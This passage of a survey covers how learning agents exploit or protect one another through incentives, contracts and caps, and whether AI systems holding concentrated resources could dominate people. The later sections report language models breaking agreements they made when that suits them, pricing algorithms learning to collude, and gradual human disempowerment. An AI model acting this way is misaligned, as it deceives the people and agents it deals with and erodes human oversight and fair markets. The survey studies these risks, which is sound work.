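The seller has to be able to wait for revenue. The item costs nothing to produce in this model, but if each unit cost 0.2, the seller would spend 120 before its first sale. A poorer seller might have to charge from the start.

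### Playing against a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a strategic player, the optimizer, can gain in ordinary two-player games without payments. Their benchmark was the Stackelberg value, what the optimizer would get if it publicly committed to the best possible strategy and the other player then chose its best response. They proved that, under mild conditions, an optimizer can get almost this much per round against any no-regret learner just by playing a fixed strategy and waiting for the learner to respond.

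In the data-format example, agent 1's Stackelberg value is 3. If agent 1 uses Y in every round, agent 2 adds 1 to its regret each time it uses X. If agent 2's regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, it has therefore used X at most 100 times. Agent 1 gets its preferred format without paying anything, provided it can do without income in the rounds when agent 2 uses X.

A history of playing X makes this slower. If the two agents have already used X together for 100 rounds, agent 2 has earned 300 more from X than it would have from Y. A mean-based agent 2 would take another 300 rounds to follow agent 1 to Y. Agent 1 can thus wait instead of spending money, but only if agent 2 is willing to switch. If agent 2 also holds out, both get 0.

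The guarantee can also fail when there is more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer gets less than its Stackelberg value.

### Which learning rules can be exploited

Deng and colleagues found that an optimizer can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg value from a mean-based learner with three or more actions. They found that it can't when the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, when the learner has only two actions, or when the learner has no swap regret.

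Swap regret is a stricter test than ordinary regret. Suppose a learner plays A in the first half of a game and B in the second. Ordinary regret compares its reward with what it would have earned by playing A, B or C throughout. Swap regret also compares its reward with what it would have earned by playing C whenever it played B. A learner with no swap regret can't use earlier gains from one action to make up for repeatedly taking a bad one.

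| Learning rule | What a strategic party can get per round in the long run |
|---|---|
| Mean-based, three or more actions | More than the Stackelberg value in some games |
| Any no-regret rule, two actions | The Stackelberg value at most |
| No swap regret | The Stackelberg value at most |
| Mean-based buyer | Almost the full value of the item |
| Mean-based buyer that never bids above its value | Between the best fixed price and the full value |
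| Buyer with no regret towards its own lower-value behaviour | The income from the best fixed price |

The two-action result doesn't protect the buyer in the example, because Deng and colleagues leave out private values that change from round to round. With three possible values and two options, this buyer effectively chooses among eight plans.

In the last row, the buyer follows Braverman and colleagues' remedy and compares its results at each value with what it would have earned by behaving as it did when the item was worth less. When the item was worth ¼, the buyer stopped buying after round 800. It would have done better to stop then when the item was worth ½ as well. A buyer that learns from this comparison limits the seller to about 300. If the buyer only refuses to bid more than the item is worth, the seller can still earn at least 350.

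Having no swap regret makes a learner harder to exploit, but it can also make the learner easier to figure out. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can find its best commitment fairly quickly against a learner with no swap regret. Against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds the optimizer needs grows exponentially with the number of actions.

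An agent can even benefit from being exploitable. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024), Guruganesh and colleagues studied a principal that can change the contract over time and knows its agent is a no-regret learner. The best changing contract divides the gain between the principal and the agent, whereas the seller in Braverman and colleagues' auction could take nearly everything. Guruganesh and colleagues found that a mean-based agent can end up better off than one with no swap regret, because the principal offers it a different sequence of contracts.

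## What protects the weaker side

A weaker agent has no real protection if its share depends on what its partner offers. Researchers have tried several protections, from letting agents refuse payments to having a separate program control all incentives.

### Refusing payments

LIO's recipients had to accept every reward other agents sent them, and one ended up pulling a lever for a reward smaller than what it lost by pulling it. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis (Chelărescu, 2021), gave LIO agents an extra action that discards incoming rewards. The giver still loses whatever it sent.

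The thesis measures the exploitation of agent i as

eᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ without incentives − Gᵢ with incentives).

The first G is what the agent earns when all agents learn only from the environment's rewards. The second is what it earns when agents can pay one another, including the payments it receives. An agent is exploited if it would have earned more without payments.

The main test was two-player Escape Room with the reward for leaving cut from 10 to 1.1. With a reward of 10, independent learners both go to the closed door and get −1 each, so an agent that pulls the lever for nothing seems no worse off. With a reward of 1.1, they learn to stay put and get 0. Standard LIO agents still cooperated in this version, but one took the door reward while the other kept pulling the lever after the payments had stopped. When agents could reject payments, both the exploitation and the cooperation ended,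 and both agents stayed put and got 0.

Chelărescu explains that the giver never settled on a fair payment. This may be largely because the surplus in this version of the game is so small. Pulling the lever costs 1 and the door is worth 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves both agents better off. If the recipient discards a fifth of the payments it receives, the giver has to send 1.25 each time for the recipient to get 1 on average, which is more than the door is worth. Paying stops being profitable once the recipient discards more than about 9 per cent, and a learner that sometimes acts at random could easily do that. With the original reward of 10 and LIO's cap of 2, the giver could still profit if the recipient discarded almost half.

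Rejecting payments also doesn't address the actual problem, unpaid work. Once the recipient is pulling the lever unpaid, it has no payment to reject. Earlier, every payment raises its reward, so a naive learner has no immediate reason to turn one down. It would have to foresee that accepting payments now will leave it with a habit that lowers its reward later. Chelărescu proposed giving recipients the same kind of foresight that LIO gives payers, but did not test this.

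Refusing to work can be more effective. When Chelărescu ran LIO in Cleanup, the agent that cleaned the river earned about 100, while the harvester that paid it ended at about −60. Two independent learners would have earned about 5 each. Whenever the harvester tried to cut its payments, the cleaner stopped cleaning. An option to reject payments would not have helped the harvester, which was the one paying.

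### Contracts that every agent must accept

An agent can also refuse a contract before the game begins. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract, a rule for transferring reward between agents depending on what happens in the game. The contract can also include a payment on signing. If every agent accepts, it binds them all for the rest of the game. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game. A contract changes only the agents' rewards, so they can still choose any action.

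For the two prisoners, one such contract makes a defector transfer 1.5 units of reward to the other. A prisoner that defects on a cooperator then gets −1.5 instead of 0, and the cooperator gets −1.5 instead of −3. If both defect, the transfers cancel. Each prisoner does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so signing gives each −1 instead of −2.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in games where every agent can see the full state, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward if the available contracts are varied enough. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats.) This guarantee is stronger than in Jackson and Wilkie's model, where simultaneous offers can lead to an inefficient outcome.

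However, the same proof shows that the proposer can keep the whole surplus. The others accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than refusing, so the most the proposer can get is

W − Σ Vⱼ,

where W is the highest possible total and Vⱼ is what each other agent j would get if the contract failed. For the two prisoners, this is −2 − (−2) = 0. The proposer can reach it by adding a signing fee of 1 to the contract above.

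| Arrangement | Proposer or payer | Other prisoner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| One-sided payment of just over 1 | about −1 | about −2 | −3 |
| Contract without a signing fee | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Contract with a fee of just under 1 | about 0 | about −2 | −2 |

A prisoner that can propose a contract does better than one that can only pay, because the contract also makes the proposer's own cooperation worthwhile and lets the proposer charge for it. The other prisoner gains almost nothing in either case, because its veto guarantees only its fallback payoff.

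That guarantee is only as good as the fallback, so a veto protects the weaker side better when that side also has a good alternative. If the proposer could credibly threaten a fine of 1 for refusing to sign, the other prisoner's fallback would drop to −3 and the fee could rise to almost 2. If the other prisoner could leave and get −1.2 elsewhere, the fee could be no more than 0.2.

Christoffersen and colleagues find that the equilibrium can be inefficient when agents share the right to propose contracts, an arrangement that might seem fairer. An agent may use its own contract to steer the game towards a situation where it has more to gain by refusing the next agent's proposal. They conclude that a designer who wants fair outcomes has to limit the size of transfers, which may reduce total reward.

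They also tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In their training method, MOCA, agents first play under randomly chosen contracts to learn what each contract is worth to them, then learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, MOCA matched or beat a single controller trained to maximize the total reward, except in Harvest with two agents, where there was little conflict to resolve.

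In one of these games, an ambulance loses 100 for every step it is stuck behind slower cars, while each car loses 1 per step. The cars have no reason of their own to give way, so the ambulance proposes a contract that transfers reward to them for letting it pass. Contracts again did about as well as the single controller.

These results cover total reward only, so they don't show how much the proposers kept. The researchers also set the form of each contract and left the proposer one number to choose, such as the payment for each piece of waste cleared. During the second part of MOCA's training, only two of the non-proposing agents decided on each contract, to help the agents explore. With eight agents, this left five with no say over a given contract at that stage.

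### Changing what agents regard as fair

Some methods protect weaker agents by giving every agent a dislike of inequality. With two agents, a method called inequity aversion replaces agent i's reward rᵢ with

rᵢ − α max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. The number α sets how much an agent minds being behind, and β how much it minds being ahead.

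Demir and colleagues show that an agent's dislike of being behind can encourage it to defect when agents have different payoffs. In their example, the second of two prisoners serves five extra years in every outcome. If both cooperate, they get −1 and −6, so the second is behind by 5. If only the second defects, they get −3 and −5, so it is behind by 2. Its gain from defecting therefore rises from 1 to 1 + 3α, where α is how strongly it dislikes being behind.

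Their correction compares each agent's position within its own range of rewards:

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far).

For the second prisoner, −6 becomes (−6 + 8)/(−5 + 8) = 2/3, the same as the first prisoner's score for mutual cooperation. Neither is behind, so neither has a grievance. If the second prisoner defects, it scores 1 while the first scores 0, and it loses β for being ahead. If β is more than 1, it does better by cooperating with a cooperator.

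Demir and colleagues also multiply α and β by a weight φᵢ for each agent, so that fairness matters more for agents with more influence over the environment. A third change lets agents learn how others are doing from the agents they can see, without access to everyone's rewards.

Tests of the combined method used unequal versions of two games, with ten runs of each. In Coins, two agents of different colours collect coins, and taking a coin of the other's colour reduces the other agent's reward. In one version, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other earned 0.5. In another, whenever one of the agents took a coin of the other's colour, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. Harvest had ten agents. In one version, five earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. In another, half the agents had a wider tagging beam.

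In the Coins game with unequal rewards, ordinary learners took every coin they could and earned about zero on average. Standard inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked less well on the high-reward agent. With the corrected version, both agents learned faster and collected only their own coins.

The harm from comparing raw rewards was clearest in Harvest. Under standard inequity aversion, low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Under a related method that penalizes unequal ratios of rewards, both types fired their beams equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were targeting them to narrow the gap. The corrected version of that method removed this difference, but Demir and colleagues changed all three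 parts of the method at once, so the results don't show how much each part contributed.

Setting the weights also requires judging which agent is stronger, which isn't always obvious. Among ordinary learners, the agent that could make its own coins appear earned less, despite its apparent advantage, because its partner took many of those coins. The researchers set the weights by hand and gave the partner the larger one (13.5 compared with 8, for inequity aversion).

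Normalization could also hide exploitation, because it uses the range of rewards an agent has received. Suppose a strong partner has always kept an agent's running total between 0 and 1, although the total could have reached 10 under fairer terms. When the total is 1, the agent gets the top normalized score of 1 and appears to be doing as well as it could.

The main limit on this protection is that it works by changing agents' own motives. A selfish giver without the added term would still offer just over 1 for a prisoner's cooperation and keep the rest. *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method with the same limit, in which an agent values each new reward less if it has recently had many. In a game where one agent could move twice as fast as the other, this method left more apples for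 the slower agent when apples were plentiful, but hardly changed the faster agent's behaviour when they were scarce.

### A central incentive designer

In another approach, a separate program that doesn't play the game sets the incentives and aims to raise the total reward. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapts LIO's method to build such a program. Like LIO, the program needs access to the agents' policy parameters or a model of them.

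In Escape Room with five agents, where two were needed at the lever, the designer reached a net total of about 26. Three agents earned 10 each for leaving, two lost 1 each at the lever, and the designer gave those two a reward of just over 1 each. With ten agents and five at the lever, the net total was about 40.

The designer prevented the agents at the lever from losing out, but it gave them almost none of the gain. In the example with five agents, the two at the lever would end just above 0 and the other three with 10 each. Paying the two more would have lowered the designer's score, which counted only the agents' total reward minus the cost of incentives. A neutral designer can therefore produce the same lopsided split as a selfish payer if its objective ignores how the reward is divided.

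Yang, Wang and colleagues also tested a designer whose score did include equality. The designer set income taxes in the Gather-Trade-Build game to maximize total production multiplied by a measure of equality. Its taxes led to less equality than the US federal tax schedule but more production, and even the less skilled agents had higher incomes after tax. In one run, though, the designer first raised its score by taxing high earners until incomes were nearly equal. Production then collapsed, and the designer had to find a different policy.

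*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removes the need to know how the agents learn. It uses records of past play to estimate, for each situation, which action would be best for the group and which would be best for the agent itself. If the two differ, it changes the incentives to favour the action that is best for the group. If they agree, it is designed to avoid giving any reward.

In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow came closer than the 2022 designer to the result of agents that shared all their rewards. It also avoided the unnecessary rewards that the 2022 designer gave the harvester. Its performance became erratic late in training as the agents' behaviour drifted away from what it had learned, so Guresti and colleagues restarted the agents every 1,000 episodes.

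Participants could not reward or penalize one another in either study, so neither study tested a designer against a powerful participant. Suppose a designer wants a prisoner to cooperate, but a participant with a large budget offers the prisoner a reward of 3 to defect. Defecting was already better than cooperating by 1, so the designer must offer more than 4. Both designers' incentives were limited to 2 in Escape Room, which would have been too little. To be sure of prevailing, a designer needs more incentive power than any participant, or than all of them combined if they work together.

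A program with that much power is itself a danger to the agents it is meant to protect. If someone replaced the total reward in its objective with the reward of a single agent, the same method would train all the other agents to serve that one. The program would need restraints, such as a limit on the rewards it can give and an objective that participants can inspect. It would also be less of a threat to agents that could leave.

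### When caps help

A rule-maker could limit the incentives the strong agent can use instead of outspending it. A cap on fines has to be low enough to prevent exploitation but high enough to keep whatever cooperation the fines support. The earlier example of five agents contributing to a public good shows this trade-off. Four weak agents can each impose a fine of 0.05, contributing costs an agent 0.4, and the strong agent can also demand tribute. The table shows what happens under different caps on the strong agent's fine if that agent demands as much as it can.

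| Cap on the strong agent's fine | Do weak agents contribute? | Largest tribute from each | Each weak agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | just under 1.75 | about −0.35 |
| 0.5 | Yes | just under 0.25 | about 1.15 |
| 0.26 | Yes | just under 0.01 | about 1.39 |
| 0.14 | No | just under 0.14 | about −0.14 |

A weak agent that refuses to contribute faces the strong agent's fine plus 0.15 from the other three weak agents. These fines must total more than 0.4 to make it contribute, so the best cap on the strong agent's fine is just over 0.25. With a cap of 0.14, nobody contributes, but the strong agent can still use its fines to collect tribute. If the rule-maker also raised the weak agents' limits to 0.14, they would do better, because all five agents would then contribute and gain 2 each. Caps on the strong may need to come with more power for the weak, or a way for them to pool their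 fines.

Caps on payments can help or hurt the recipient, depending on what the payments are for. In the data-format example, a cap of 3 protects agent 2. Agent 1 can't buy the switch, so agent 2 gets 300 over 100 rounds instead of 136.

In Escape Room, by contrast, LIO's cap of 2 keeps the agent at the lever from getting an equal share. A cap also weakens competition between givers. When two givers value a recipient's choice at 3 and 5, the recipient can earn just over 3. If neither can offer more than 1, the recipient earns at most 1 and no longer has a reason to choose the more valuable option.

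Contracts allow a more precise limit, but the rule-maker has to know which transfers create the surplus and which only divide it. Capping the prisoners' signing fee at 0.5 would give the proposer −0.5 and the other prisoner −1.5, with no loss in total. But a cap of 0.5 on every transfer would also block the payment of more than 1 that deters defection, and both prisoners would go back to −2.

### Subsidies for a weaker team

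An outside party can help the weaker side instead of limiting the stronger one. *Offsetting Unequal Competition through RL-assisted Incentive Schemes* (Koley, Maiti and colleagues, 2022) tests this in a race between two teams of two agents. When an agent reaches a landmark first, both members of its team get a reward of 30 and both opponents get a penalty of 30. That agent also becomes slightly faster in later races. One team starts with two fast agents, and the other with one fast and one slow.

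The weaker team first received a 10 per cent larger reward for each win. This balanced the teams' rewards for a while, but then the stronger team pulled ahead permanently. The bonus was the same whichever member won, so the weaker team had no special reason to send its slow member to the landmark. That agent rarely won, so it improved slowly.

They then made the bonus depend on which agent won. The weaker team got 39 for a win by its fast member and 60 for a win by its slow one. The slow agent began going for the landmark more often and caught up. But the bonus stayed the same once it was no longer needed, and the weaker team ended up with more reward than the stronger one.

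To avoid overshooting, Koley and colleagues tried bonuses that changed with the remaining gap.

| Bonus based on | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference in wins | Rewards became equal and the bonus faded away |
| Difference in speed | Speeds became equal, but the weaker team still earned less |
| Speed, with a learned bonus for the slow agent | Almost as balanced as with wins |
| Speed, with a learned bonus for the whole team | The bonus stayed too high and the weaker team moved ahead |

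Speed was a poor guide because the slow agent also had to learn to play well, which took longer than becoming fast. For the same reason, equal budgets might not give two agents equal influence if one has much more practice at using incentives. However, Koley and colleagues subsidized winning, and their agents couldn't pay or fine one another, so it remains untested whether a temporary subsidy would help a weaker giver.

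### Which protection fits which inequality

The five inequalities call for different protections, and each protection leaves some of the problem unsolved.

| Inequality | What can help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give incentives | A designer that pays on behalf of those who can't, or the right to propose contracts | The designer needs restraint, and a lone proposer can keep the surplus |
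| How much each can spend | Caps, subsidies and rival payers | A badly set cap can block cooperation or a fairer price |
| How much effect each unit has | Caps based on what the recipient loses, not on what the giver spends | The rule-maker has to know how much each recipient is affected |
| Foresight | Recipients that also look ahead, and the ability to stop unpaid work | Naive learners may notice the harm too late |
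| Ability to refuse or leave | A veto together with a good alternative | A veto alone doesn't stop fines or improve a poor fallback |

Foresight is the hardest of these advantages to offset with rules. A contract protects an agent only if the agent can judge the terms, and a naive learner may accept terms that look good based on its past experience but leave it worse off later. Limits on spending don't help against an extortioner or M-FOS, since both exploit a partner through ordinary moves in the game.

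## Whether concentrated AI-held resources would dominate people and smaller AI systems

Most of the learning agents described so far were small programs in simple games. The same inequalities could matter far more if AI systems held a large share of the world's money, computing power and services. The worry that they would then dominate everyone else rests on four premises:

1. AI systems, or firms acting through them, come to control much of what others need.
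2. This control lets them reward and penalize others.
3. People and smaller AI systems have poor fallbacks or can't refuse.
4. The advantage feeds itself, so the gap keeps growing.

If all four are true, the stronger side can set the terms on which others work, trade and get services. But if people have good alternatives, even a very rich AI system has to offer them something better, and if its lead doesn't grow, rivals may catch up. Getting a better price isn't domination, because a seller who overcharges someone by 2 per cent for a car has no power over them afterwards.

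### Who owns the money

An AI agent can control money that it doesn't own. If a person lets an agent spend $100 for her and can stop it at any time, a better agent gives her an advantage over other people. An AI system would have power of its own only if it controlled money, computers or services that nobody could in practice take back. Many companies may end up between these two cases, with agents that set prices and choose suppliers faster than any manager can check their decisions.

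*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with resources that people own. It defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents or from differences in the agents' quality and number. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the concern about AI systems themselves. It argues that people could lose influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that dependence would weaken as AI systems took over the work.

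Under current law, an AI system generally can't own property or be a party to a contract, but it can act for someone who can. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, lets software agents form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. Many other questions remain open. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a report on a trading experiment, even claims that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

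Companies are already building payment systems for AI agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) mentions Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped to develop. The protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" that record what a user has authorized, so the agent spends the user's money and has none of its own. A program that held the only key to a cryptocurrency account would be harder to stop, because no bank would have to approve its payments.

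In Anthropic's experiment, one participant told her AI agent that it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in its office on the agent's behalf, so a company still has custody of them.

### Control of what others need

Sharp and colleagues give several reasons why a few organizations could gain most of the power that agents provide. Only a few large companies can afford to train the most capable models. Cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions decide which services an agent can connect to, and on what terms. An organization with enough money can also run many agents at once, which is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool.

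Other factors work against concentration. Models are becoming cheaper to run, and some developers let anyone download theirs, although users still need computers and engineers to run them. A basic agent may be good enough for most everyday tasks. Adding more agents helps less when they are alike, because their results increasingly overlap. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

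Agents could even weaken some existing concentrations of power. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) notes that online platforms already have great power over their users and argues that users' own agents could do much to reduce it. For example, an agent that compares prices at ten shops makes its user less dependent on what any one shop displays.

All this supports a forecast of concentration among companies, but it doesn't show that AI systems are acquiring resources beyond their owners' control.

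### Whether language models respond to payments

Resources give power over others only if the others respond to offers and threats. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to payments in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with 3 added to every payoff. They told each model to maximize its own points. Recent models almost always defected when they had no way to make a deal.

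In another version, each model proposed a contract that set payments between the players based on their actions. The players voted, and the most popular contract applied to the game. The average score rose from 0.07 without contracts to 0.80 with them, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. Some models did much better than others.

| Model | Average score with contracts |
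|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 |

Full cooperation gives the highest total in these games, so both versions of Gemini could average more than 1 only at their partners' expense. All the models had the same right to propose contracts and the same means to pay, so wealth can't explain the gaps. General ability doesn't fully explain them either. Gemini did better without reasoning than with it, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Claude's score was also among the least certain, at ±0.29.

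Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The average score rose to almost 1, but the score of the better version of Gemini fell from 1.14 to 1.00 because its extra gain had depended on weaker partners, which had become rare.

Contracts in *CoopEval* take effect automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that when language models have to carry out an agreement themselves, they often break it if that suits them. Forbidding them to break agreements, or using repeated dealings to give them an incentive to keep them, made them more reliable but often substantially reduced the value they obtained. Whoever enforces agreements between such models could therefore have a great deal of influence.

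### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Several experiments pair a strong language model with a weak one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, the buyer had a spending limit, and both knew the retail price. Each of the nine models played both roles.

To measure the effect of unequal strength, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a sale under every pairing of models. The table shows how the average price differed from the average when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides.

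| Weak model | Price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 2% higher | 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 2% higher | 8% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | about 1% higher | 7% lower |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, and a fall in price cuts a seller's profit by a far larger percentage than it cuts the price. If an item costs a seller 80 and would normally sell for 95, a price 14 per cent lower reduces the profit from 15 to less than 2. However, the average price in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably accounts for most of the difference.

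Weak models also made mistakes that cost their users money regardless of what the other side did. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its spending limit in about 12 per cent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8 per cent as a seller. DeepSeek-R1 made each mistake in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Buyers overspent more often when their limits were low, so overspending was most common for the users who could least afford it.

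Anthropic tested AI agents of unequal strength in a market for people's own belongings. In December 2025, it gave 69 employees $100 each to spend. Its language model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without asking for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

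For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. Participants also completed about two more deals with Opus. Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling agents to bargain aggressively, after accounting for the higher prices requested by people who did so.

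The participants didn't seem to notice the gap. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who don't know they are getting worse deals have no reason to switch agents or refuse a deal.

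Everyone in this experiment started with the same budget, so it tests bargaining skill rather than wealth. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

### Richer and poorer buyers

Zhu and colleagues also varied the buyer's budget, from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. Buyers with more money got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest average discounts. They tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it. Some revealed their budgets and then paid more than the retail price.

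The test's design may explain part of the gap. If an item sells for 100 and costs the seller 80, a buyer in the middle group has a budget of 90. Any purchase within that budget brings a discount of at least 10 per cent, while a buyer with 120 can pay the full price. A buyer with a small budget can also end up with nothing.

The result doesn't show that wealth is generally a disadvantage, because the budget was only a spending limit and a larger one gave the buyer no new way to reward or penalize the seller. Outside the experiment, a rich buyer might pay for exclusive supply, buy out a rival or wait longer for a better offer. But the experiment does support an earlier point about private information, since a seller that learns a buyer's budget can ask for more.

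### When one side can manage alone

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested unequal fallbacks by pairing each language model with a copy of itself. The two players cross a board of mostly red and blue squares and use up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player has red chips and the other has blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets 0.

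On 40 of the boards, the red player could finish alone, while the blue player needed at least one red chip and so would get 0 without a deal. The players could promise to use their chips for each other's steps, but across all the boards they broke about a third of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players agree in advance which squares each would pay for, and enforced these contracts automatically. On the unequal boards, the contracts raised the blue player's average reward by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the red player's. The red player could have asked for much more than it gave, but in 49 per cent of cases the two sides agreed to pay for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to work out how a contract could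 give the stronger player a better route.

The results were more unequal when players could promise each other up to 20 points for finishing. In 39 per cent of cases on the unequal boards, only one player received points from the other. Both players may still gain from such a deal, so it isn't necessarily exploitation. If the red player gives up a chip worth 5 points, and this lets the blue player finish with 70, blue can give red 20 and keep 50. Red then has a net gain of 15, and blue gets 50 instead of 0.

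A strong position therefore doesn't automatically lead to a one-sided deal, at least with these models. But they may have been fair only because they missed opportunities to do better for themselves, which more capable models might find.

Outside such games, Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more on AI agents and to suffer more when a service is poor or stops working. If public offices design their services around agents, people without one could fall behind even though nobody is bargaining with them.

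A supplier can also exploit a customer's dependence by threatening to cut off service. Suppose a small firm earns 100 a month with one supplier's AI service and could earn 60 with another's. The first supplier can use this threat to demand almost 40 a month. If no other supplier exists and the firm would earn nothing without the service, the supplier can demand almost 100. The threat works the same way whether a manager or an AI agent makes it.

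### Whether an advantage grows

The worry also depends on an advantage growing over time. Sharp and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A company with a lot of data trains better agents, which attract more users, whose activity provides more data. Smaller rivals may be unable to keep up.

Differences in spending could have a similar effect, because an agent's price need not rise with the amount spent through it. Suppose a better agent costs $200 a year and saves its user 2 per cent on every purchase. It is worth buying only for someone who spends more than $10,000 a year through it. A person who spends $5,000 saves $100, which doesn't cover the price. A firm that spends $1 million saves $20,000 and can put some of that towards an even better agent.

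Like an early lead in budget, the gap need not keep widening. The firm's savings shrink if the other side also gets a better agent, just as Gemini's extra gain disappeared once weaker models became rare. It may also run out of purchases where bargaining makes a difference.

The trading experiments can't settle this, because no participant could use its gains to get a stronger model. Bansal and colleagues note that their market is static and its agents don't learn from earlier deals, and they propose studying repeated trading in later work. The premise that the advantage compounds therefore has the least support from experiments with language models.

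### Gains from trade and rivalry

People may be better off with a weaker agent than with none. Someone who gets $2.68 too little for an old lamp may still be glad to have sold it without effort. In Anthropic's experiment, 46 per cent of participants who answered the question said they would pay for a similar service.

Rivalry between strong AI systems could protect weaker ones, just as a recipient can demand more when there is a second giver. But the recipient has to compare offers. Bansal and colleagues studied this in a simulated market where some agents looked for restaurants and building contractors on behalf of customers, and others represented the businesses. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the three best matches for each request, they came close to the best possible result for customers.

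However, the customers' agents did not compare offers well. Across the models tested, they chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Where the first offer won 60 per cent of the time, the third won only 13 per cent. If three sellers offer prices of 8, 9 and 10 in random order, an agent that always takes the first offer pays 9 on average, while one that waits for all three and takes the lowest pays 8. A business with more computing power might also win customers simply by replying faster.

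When the number of businesses in the search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

Rivals may also stop competing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and poor coordination. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit agreement. Having several suppliers doesn't protect a weaker party if the suppliers' agents all learn to charge the same high price.

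### Taxes, law and equal starting budgets

Human ownership gives governments someone to tax, fine or sue. Ng and colleagues describe two standard ways to make agents pay for the harm they do. A government can tax each unit of harm, but it has to know roughly how much the harm costs and be able to collect the tax. It can also issue a fixed number of permits and let agents trade them, so the market sets the price. Permits limit total harm but don't stop concentration, because the richest agent may be able to outbid others whose activities are more useful.

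Legal action is easier when someone has done a clear wrong. Sharp and colleagues point out that unequal agents may cause many small disadvantages that add up. A person who pays slightly too much in hundreds of transactions may have no single deal to complain about, and Anthropic's participants might not have complained at all. Limiting agents' power might also slow innovation. A government that relied on one company to provide agents for everyone could strengthen that company's position.

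Another approach is to make starting positions fairer. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomasev and colleagues suggest giving each user's agent the same initial amount of a virtual currency to bid for resources. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better ones.

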